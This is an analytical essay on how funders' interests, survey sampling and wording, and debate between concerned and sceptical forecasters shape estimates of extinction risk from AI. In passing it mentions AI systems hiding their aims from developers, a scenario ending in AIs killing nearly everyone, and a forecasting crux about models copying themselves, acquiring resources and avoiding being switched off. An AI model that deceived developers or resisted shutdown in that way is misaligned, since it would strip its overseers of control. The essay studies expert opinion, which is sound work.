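Some funders have offered money for arguments against their own views. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its views on AI. It published its own probabilities, and an entrant could win by moving them in either direction. The fund was part of the community that worried about AI, and it had given AI Impacts $250,000, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. FTX went bankrupt that November,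 and the fund closed before awarding the main prizes.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. Several winning essays argued for less alarm. One estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI system would come to hide its aims from its developers without some special cause. Another argued that low interest rates showed financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Zach Freitas-Groff's comparison of AI with past extinctions and inventions also won a prize.

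A funder that wanted only support for its beliefs would not have done this. But the contests were a limited test of open-mindedness, because the funder chose the judges and set the questions, which asked for probabilities about AGI. People who, like Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think such probabilities are meaningless had little reason to enter. Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the practices that hold the AI safety community together, and these contests may have helped to do so while also rewarding sceptics.

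The prizes were also small compared with regular funding. The 2023 contest paid out about 1% of what Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute in its listed grants. A prize can pay for a sceptic's essay, but not for the years of salaries a research programme needs. Awarding a prize also doesn't show that the funder changed its mind. To show that, the funder would have to publish its estimates from before and after reading the entries, and explain the difference.

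### The larger sums in building AI

Many people who can do technical safety research could earn more by making AI systems more capable, especially if they received shares, so acting on a high risk estimate can mean giving up income. In August 2026, OpenAI was taking in money at a rate of about $40 billion a year, enough to bring in the $19.1 million from Open Philanthropy's grants in a little over four hours. Anyone who suspects safety researchers of exaggerating for money has to explain why they didn't choose the better-paid work.

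This argument is weaker for people who couldn't get a job at an AI company, such as some writers, organisers and philosophers, whose best career option may be a safety organisation. It doesn't apply to people who work on safety inside an AI company and get both the salary and the sense of purpose.

AI companies gain if investors expect powerful AI soon, and lose if governments think it is dangerous enough to restrict. An estimate that combines an early date with a low risk therefore suits them best. Safety organisations benefit most from an early date and a risk that is high but can still be reduced, because an organisation that declared disaster certain would find it hard to explain what a donation could achieve.

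Both sides thus benefit from the belief that powerful AI is coming soon. Critics have called *AI 2027* an investor pitch for OpenAI, since the leading company in the story grows enormously valuable within a few years. But the writers say they hope their scenario doesn't happen, and in one of its two endings the AIs kill nearly everyone, which seems unlikely to attract investors. A weaker version of the criticism still holds, because early dates have wealthy supporters among both optimists and pessimists. Agreement about dates between a company and a safety group is therefore less reassuring than agreement between people with opposed interests.

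Financial interests can also follow from beliefs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says in *Support us* that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, and it promises to disclose any research sponsorship from industry. These stocks gain value if the industry prospers, but people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to buy them, so the investment may reflect what they believed before they had money at stake.

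Many people outside the companies also have reasons to prefer low estimates of extinction risk. Politicians may want the economic growth that AI could bring. Researchers who study discrimination, privacy or labour rights compete for attention and grants with those who study existential risk. In Scientific American, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven complains that vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent problems. He may be right, and his interest in the matter doesn't show that he is wrong, just as a donor's interest doesn't show that Grace is wrong.

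A reader can allow for an interest without ignoring the person who has it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. The company that built it would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe, and 60% of the time if it were dangerous. When the company calls the system safe, the reader's estimate should fall only to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

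If the company instead warns that the system is dangerous, the estimate should rise to 80%, because that warning is four times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. By the same reasoning, a low risk estimate from a safety organisation is more informative than a high one.

The calculation assumes that warnings hurt the company. Some critics think they are good advertising, because a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful. If the company would be just as likely to issue the warning about a safe system as about a dangerous one, the warning isn't evidence of danger, and the estimate should stay at 50%. A warning is more convincing when it hurts the company in a way that advertising wouldn't, such as by leading to a cancelled product or a rule that binds the company as well as its rivals.

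## How surveys choose experts and word questions about risk

The widely reported claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction comes from a survey by AI Impacts. To get a number like this, surveyors have to decide who counts as an expert, persuade some of those people to answer, word the question, and reduce thousands of answers to one. Each step can change the number, even if every respondent is honest.

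### Who counts as an expert

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people it could reach. In 2023 AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at any of six leading venues for AI research: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. This rule is public, and it stops the organisers from picking people who agree with them. But it selects people for their skill at AI research, and as far as Grace, Stewart and colleagues know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Few were specialists in the dangers of AI either, since only about 10% said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

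Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the list of conferences leaves out the main ones on AI and ethics. Researchers at those conferences often study harms that AI already causes and might give lower probabilities of extinction. The list probably also underrepresents people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. AI Impacts acknowledged this problem in its next survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

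A survey can instead look for people who know about AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, 99% of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They are likely to know the arguments much better than a typical conference author, but self-selection should affect this panel more. Each way of choosing experts has drawbacks, so readers need to know which one was used to produce a quoted number.

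### From 20,066 addresses to four results

Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 authors. About 1,600 of the addresses didn't work, and 2,778 (15%) of the remaining 18,459 people responded. The survey took a typical respondent about 16 minutes. The team offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, after a trial in which a paid group responded at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid one.

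To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. Nearly everyone answered one of three questions about extinction, as well as a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the latter, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

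| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad", assuming it exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

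The 100-year question has few answers because the other respondents received one of the other two extinction questions, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Some critics have wrongly thought that most respondents skipped it. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the end of the survey, and people answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. AI Impacts calculates that even if all the missing answers had come from the least worried people, the median would still be 5%.

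The first three questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but that some evidence suggests the share is low. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore describe only part of what the researchers estimated.

### The median and the mean

The first question has a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so one newspaper could report a one-in-twenty chance and another nearly one in six from the same answers. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%. If the researcher who answered 80% had answered 20%, the mean would have been 10.4% and the median would still have been 5%.

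The median gives the view of a researcher in the middle of the group. The mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researcher to believe and wants to weight them all equally. But a few careless answers can change the mean a lot. If some people write 50% when they mean "I don't know", the mean will exaggerate how worried the group is.

### The researchers who didn't answer

More than 15,000 researchers with working addresses did not respond. If their views differ from respondents' views, the results suffer from non-response bias. Grace and colleagues defend the 15% response rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. By that standard, the team did a reasonable job of getting people to respond, but a survey with a typical response rate can still give biased results.

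One can calculate how much bias a given difference in willingness to respond would cause. Suppose that worried researchers, meaning those who put the risk at 10% or more, are *r* times as likely to respond as the others. If they make up a share *s* of the respondents, their share of everyone invited is

true share = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

About 40% of respondents gave at least 10%, although the exact figure depends on the question. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, their true share would be

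0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 18%

Smaller differences have smaller effects:

| How much likelier worried researchers are to respond | True share who are worried |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 31% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 3 times | 18% |

A threefold difference in response rates seems too large for this survey. With an overall response rate of 15%, it would mean that 33% of the worried researchers responded but only 11% of the others. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Researchers could have stayed away because of the questions about extinction only if they recognised the organisers, remembered an earlier survey, followed a link to one, or opened this survey and looked.

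The differences the team could measure were also smaller. It looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry responded at 61% of the average rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. A person's job and seniority affect how much spare time they have and how much they value $50. Opinions about a subject the invitation didn't mention probably didn't have a much stronger effect on who responded.

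These gaps in the sample don't seem to have raised the estimates much. Respondents from industry and academia had the same median of 5%. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median of 10%, so including more of them would probably raise the estimates. However, the low response from highly cited researchers supports Mitchell's prediction that the survey would attract more junior people. She ignored her own invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her.

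AI Impacts' best evidence against serious bias comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to sound an alarm, so the participation of committed activists can't explain the median.

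A milder bias is harder to rule out, and it could still change the survey's main result. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If such people were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up only half of everyone invited. Any larger difference would put the true median below 5%. AI Impacts' claim that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more is therefore less secure than its claim that many researchers take the risk seriously, which could still be true if the median were 2% or 3%.

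Some people refuse because of the survey's content. Thomas Dietterich declined after reading the questions because he objected to the survey's perspective. AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. It notes that these people can see only the first three pages, and that only the third mentions extinction. In 2024 it invited people who didn't want to take part to explain why. Only 12 did, which is too few to estimate anything, and two of them mentioned the consequences they expected such research to have.

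A better test would be to offer a much larger payment to a random group of researchers and compare their answers with everyone else's. AI Impacts suggests something similar. A cheaper option would be to compare people who responded at once with people who responded only after the last reminder. If the late group were less worried, the people who never responded probably would be too.

### Small changes in the question

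The risk of extinction or disempowerment from AI includes the risk from losing control of advanced AI, so the second can't be larger than the first. Yet the researchers who were asked only about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked the broader question gave 5%. The means were 19.4% and 16.2%, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had produced the same two medians. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates, as it did when Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same kind of error about the invasion of Poland.

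The answers also depended on whether respondents had to consider other outcomes. The combined mean for the three questions about extinction was about 16.6%. When nearly the same people divided 100% among five possible outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, they gave the "extremely bad" one an average of 9%. One would expect the second figure to be higher, because that question assumes that the machines exist and its worst category is, if anything, broader. A plausible explanation from support theory is that people who must assign a probability to every outcome think more about the good ones, and so leave less for the worst one.

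Dietterich also complained to Scientific American that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, though not every researcher believes it will be. He is right that people can misuse the answers by leaving out the assumption. But the question with this assumption had the lowest mean answer of the four, so the assumption doesn't explain the high estimates elsewhere in the survey.

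Wording had even larger effects on dates. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The team combined the two because it didn't know which was more accurate. It also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. The date for a 50% chance was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

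Some wording changes made no detectable difference. When the team added research on bias in AI systems to its examples of safety research, respondents gave safety research about the same priority as before. But experts' answers about the distant future can change greatly when the structure of the question changes.

### Odds and percentages

The largest wording effect was among members of the public. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI in two ways, and Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. For example, if one group had said 5%, the other would have said about 1 in 20 million.

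The lower answers came from people who had first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and who then answered in the form "1 in X". The others gave percentages. Because the researchers changed the format and added examples at the same time, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Percentages may have led people to choose a small whole number, such as 1 or 5, for a danger they considered extremely unlikely. But the lightning example could have pushed answers too low by suggesting that X should be very large. At least one set of answers was badly wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

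No comparable experiment on AI researchers seems to exist. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts gives several reasons to think they would be less affected. A researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and someone who writes 50% is unlikely to mean a tiny fraction of 1%. AI Impacts also knows of only one study that has found the effect.

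The second of these arguments is the strongest. The first assumes that people round a precise belief, but many respondents had hardly thought about the subject and may have had no probability in mind until they saw the question. For them, 5% could mean "unlikely, but not impossible", and they might have expressed the same feeling with a very different number if asked for odds.

AI Impacts' remaining argument is that if people tended to overstate small risks in this way, researchers who had thought more about AI would have corrected their estimates downward. But those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since some researchers may have thought more about AI because they were already worried about it. The preprint's figures for this group also conflict. In one table, 71% of its members give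 an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, which would put their median above 10%, but in another table their median for the same outcome is 5%.

AI Impacts could test whether the wording of the question changes experts' estimates by randomly assigning a few hundred researchers to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would first read examples of rare events. If all four medians were near 5%, the college graduates' results would be weak evidence about experts. If the median were 1 in 10,000 among researchers who gave odds after reading the examples, the 5% would not be a reliable measure of what researchers believe.

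### What changed in the fourth survey

AI Impacts asked almost the same questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

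| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, median | 5% | 10% |
| Same question, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% on the extinction questions | 41–51%, depending on the question | 51%, all three combined |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

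The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. This can happen because people tend to answer in round numbers. In the earlier example of ten researchers, if the two who said 5% had said 10% instead, the median would have doubled to 10%, but the mean would have risen only from 16.4% to 17.4%. Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried between the surveys, but it would be misleading to report that the estimated risk has doubled.

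The lower response rate is another reason for caution. If worried people were more likely to keep responding, the estimates could have risen without anyone changing their mind. The shift in expected dates fits a real change of opinion, since researchers had already moved those dates earlier between 2022 and 2023, but their median risk estimates stayed the same then.

The spread of answers may be more informative than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He is right that a non-expert can't treat the 10% as a consensus. But he goes a little too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything, because most of the researchers agreed that society should give more priority to AI safety research.

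AI Impacts published these answers more than 18 months after respondents gave them. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and the same share chose faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 34% and more than half doesn't measure how much opinion changed, though the year's incidents may have changed many minds.

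### When researchers name their own concerns

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and let them describe their concerns in their own words. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The team told Tech Brew (2025) that researchers have a wider range of hopes and fears than the public debate suggests. The 3% is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 5% median, which is an estimate of probability.

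The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. When asked an open question about their main concern, 97 name misinformation, bias or job losses, because they consider these problems almost certain or already see them happening. The other three name extinction. The share naming extinction is then 3%, and the median probability of extinction is 5%, even though each researcher's answers are consistent.

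In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Yet their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was 10%.

The London survey has weaknesses too. AI Impacts says that the survey had a 4% response rate, that it reports no attempt to measure non-response bias, and that its organisers chose whom to invite in a way outsiders can't check. AI Impacts also objects that the team apparently excluded about 20% of the completed surveys. That objection is weaker because AI Impacts later removed 23% of the responses to its own fourth survey, though it did give a reason. With so few responses to the London survey, the true share who would name existential risk could be well above or below 3%.

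Even so, the London result is some evidence about how to interpret the 5%. A 5% chance of human extinction would be an enormous danger, and we might expect people who firmly believed in it to mention it more often without prompting. Some may leave it out because they think it is far off or that they can do nothing about it. Others may have given 5% only because a survey asked for a number. Researchers could separate these groups by asking people first for their main concern, then for a probability of extinction, and then to explain any difference.

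## Whether concerned and sceptical groups move one another's estimates

AI Impacts' respondents filled in their surveys alone, but many had presumably discussed AI with colleagues for years. Discussion can improve a group's estimates by spreading evidence, or worsen them by spreading one person's mistake. Either way, a group that talks has fewer independent opinions than members, so counting worried or unworried experts can exaggerate how much evidence supports their view.

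### Cascades and double counting

Suppose 100 engineers inspect a bridge one after another, and each announces whether it is safe. Before anyone looks, the bridge is as likely to be safe as not, and each inspection is right 70% of the time. The first two engineers find a fault and say "unsafe". The third finds nothing wrong, but two of the three inspections have found a fault, so the third engineer sensibly says "unsafe" too. The third would have said "unsafe" either way, so the fourth learns nothing from that announcement and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone who follows. Economists call this an information cascade.

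All 100 engineers can end up agreeing on the strength of two inspections. If engineers trust their own inspection whenever the earlier evidence is evenly balanced, the cascade will be wrong with probability

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 16%

If all 100 had written down their own findings before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000. Everyone in the cascade acts reasonably. A cascade is easy to break, because an engineer whose instrument is right 95% of the time would have good reason to contradict all the others.

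Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) produced cascades in a laboratory by asking students, in turn, which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early draws made one possible, and in some of them the students chose the wrong urn.

A related mistake is double counting, or treating several reports of one opinion as separate evidence. If Ann puts a risk at 10% and two friends adopt her figure, a fourth person who hears 10% from all three has still heard only Ann's reasons. Something like this could easily happen with AI risk. The organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts and survey results on AI risk, and four of the seven were 5%. One participant recalled that about an eighth of the team had taken Carlsmith's chain of premises and filled in their own numbers. Any mistake in the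 choice of premises would affect all of their estimates, however carefully they chose each number.

### How many opinions a crowd is worth

There is a simple formula for the loss. Suppose *n* people's errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates then reduces error only as much as averaging this number of independent estimates:

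*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 100 people correlate at 0.3, they count as about three independent people (100 / 30.7). Adding 900 more people from the same group barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and here that limit is 3.3. But two groups of 50 count as about six if errors correlate at 0.3 within each group and not at all between them. A few people with different sources and habits of thought can therefore add more information than hundreds more people from the same group.

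The correlation in the formula is between people's errors. People can agree without sharing an error, as when a hundred people read the time from an accurate clock. Measuring the correlation requires knowing the true answer, which nobody does for human extinction, so the 0.3 is only an illustration. Sceptics' errors could also be correlated. Superforecasters who share a training in base rates and a distrust of dramatic claims, for example, could all be wrong in the same direction.

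### When talking helps a crowd

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich about facts such as Switzerland's population density. Each student answered five times, and some saw other people's answers between rounds. Those students' answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate.

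In a larger online experiment, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that when everyone had equal influence, the group's average became more accurate, because people with poor first answers revised them more than people with good ones. When one person was at the centre of the network, the average moved towards that person's answer, so it improved only if this brought it closer to the truth. In Tetlock's tournament for forecasting real events, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that people randomly assigned to teams were more accurate than people who worked alone.

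These results are hard to apply to AI risk. Discussion improved the online groups' estimates because the people who held firm tended to be the accurate ones. In geopolitical forecasting, teams soon learn who has been right. In forecasts of extinction by 2100, the people who refuse to change their estimates may be the best informed or just the most stubborn, and their colleagues will have no outcome to judge them by.

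### Four months of argument

Ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. As Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, forecasters get feedback too slowly, and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tried to get round the problem by rewarding persuasion.

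From June to October 2022, 169 people took part. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Before giving their final answers, they saw another team's forecasts and arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The institute calls the second skill intersubjective accuracy and is testing whether it is an early sign of who forecasts the distant future well.

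The final medians for 2100 were far apart, especially on AI:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI (AI experts only) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI (AI experts only) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause (all experts) | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause (all experts) | 20% | 9% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The gap between the concerned and sceptical groups also had little to do with near-term forecasts, on which they often agreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the two groups' near-term forecasts had been about equally accurate overall.

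About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to figures quoted in readers' comments on the institute's announcement. This fits the idea that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on it, although some may have become worried because they heard good arguments at a meetup. The experts may therefore be more worried than the average specialist, and their estimates contain fewer independent opinions than there are experts.

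About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. When people leave a group, or a whole field, its median estimate can change even if nobody has changed their mind. To measure persuasion, researchers therefore have to compare each person's first and last answers.

Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format for the lack of movement in estimates. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took so long, more than a week, that they had forgotten the question by the time it came. Another said they had never had a productive argument in a comment thread and wanted calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people more stubborn. These complaints are plausible and could mean that the tournament tested a weak form of debate.

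### What the worried participants expected others to say

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in the journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They note that the stalemate would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two such agents can't knowingly go on disagreeing if they started from the same assumptions, because each would treat the other's estimate as evidence and keep adjusting until they agreed.

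Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants were instead looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely where no result could embarrass them by proving them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those believers also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk.

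The pattern of extreme forecasts is weak support, because someone with good reasons to fear much more capable AI would also give high probabilities for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024. The overestimates of other participants' forecasts are better evidence, since a careful listener could have learned what those forecasts were. People often assume that others think as they do, and a person whose colleagues are all worried will hear mostly high estimates. Peter McCluskey, who took part, later wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent progress was hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

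Still, a mistake about other people's opinions isn't necessarily a mistake about AI. The same caution applies to the tournament's finding that those who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. If people tend to guess that others agree with them, anyone with an unusually high estimate will guess too high and score badly, even if that estimate is right. Sceptics lack feedback too, so someone who says 0.01% when the evidence supports 5% will probably never be shown to be wrong.

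### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and much more conversation. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, often with a neutral moderator, to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks on the project.

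The organisers chose sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. Because the organisers recruited people who disagreed strongly, the initial gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

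In this study, existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. A future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of living people would not count. The estimates for 2100 changed as follows:

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
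| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed this to the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown after the release of GPT-4 that March. One of these three said the change came from thinking harder about regulation, which the discussions may have prompted. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no reason. A second concerned group that made the same forecasts without meeting any sceptics would have shown how much of the fall came from the news.

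Lack of effort can't easily explain the result. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's series on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Moderators ran about 35 video calls between members of opposite groups, each lasting an hour.

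Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause either. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and their lists for the other side closely resembled the ones that side wrote for itself. The sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong before everyone died, while the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith and Soares had divided the problem in the same two ways. However, some participants thought the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing.

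Ezra Karger said in Rodriguez and Harris's interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have produced agreement. His reading of the eight weeks is reasonable, but nobody has tried 1,000 hours. Agreement may also be the wrong thing to expect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations and found that the most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem, without a clear winner. The sample included only scholars who finished, so it leaves out projects that broke down.

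### Questions that could narrow the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They and the organisers came up with about 250, most of which would resolve by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

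Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, illustrate how little even this question would help:

| | Chance of a "yes" | Risk estimate now | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptical) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two groups' estimates now differ by 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would increase the difference to about 30.3 points, and a "no" would reduce it to about 19.2. With a compromise probability of 22% for a "yes", the expected difference is about 21.7 points, so on average the answer would close roughly 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and got 5.35%.

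Part of the reason is mathematical. Yael's present estimate already allows for both answers:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% ≈ 22.9%

A consistent person can't expect, on average, to become less worried. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does, so the compromise probability of a "yes" is lower than hers. A question can close a large gap only if the two sides disagree strongly about its answer but agree about what the answer would mean.

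Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of such a question. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would remove nearly all of their disagreement. The real participants found no question like this, which suggests that they disagreed mainly about what comes after 2030. But the researchers didn't ask how participants would respond to several answers together, and a series of surprises could change their estimates more than any single surprise would.

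The participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same hypothetical event. Ten of the 22 said that world economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was close. Both groups included people with each view. More evidence about growth could therefore leave the participants as divided as before.

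The sceptics said they would take demonstrations of danger more seriously than theory. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if METR had reached the conclusion described in the question, but thought METR had only a 1% chance of doing so. Asking the same people again now would be informative. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't meet all the question's conditions, but people who said they would respond to demonstrations should at least be able to say how far it changed their estimates.

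### Waiting for one's friends to change their minds

For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would be 1% if that happened and 0.02% if it didn't. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 6% if they did and about 32% if they didn't.

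Trust across the groups was weaker and uneven. The concerned participants would have paid some attention to a change of mind among superforecasters, but seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question would have ignored one among the safety researchers. One sceptic said those researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they couldn't persuade the sceptic now, their later change of mind might not be a reason to follow them. This question would therefore be expected to widen the gap. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would probably end up slightly higher, since the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, while a sceptic at 0.0000001% would stay there.

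Some of this may be conformity, since people who share an employer, a forum or a group of friends can suffer socially for leaving the common view. But people also have good reason to trust those whose reasoning they know. If a careful friend who had always dismissed a danger suddenly became worried, the most likely explanation might be that he had learned something important. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this kind of trust is the more likely explanation, though it accepts that its data don't separate the two.

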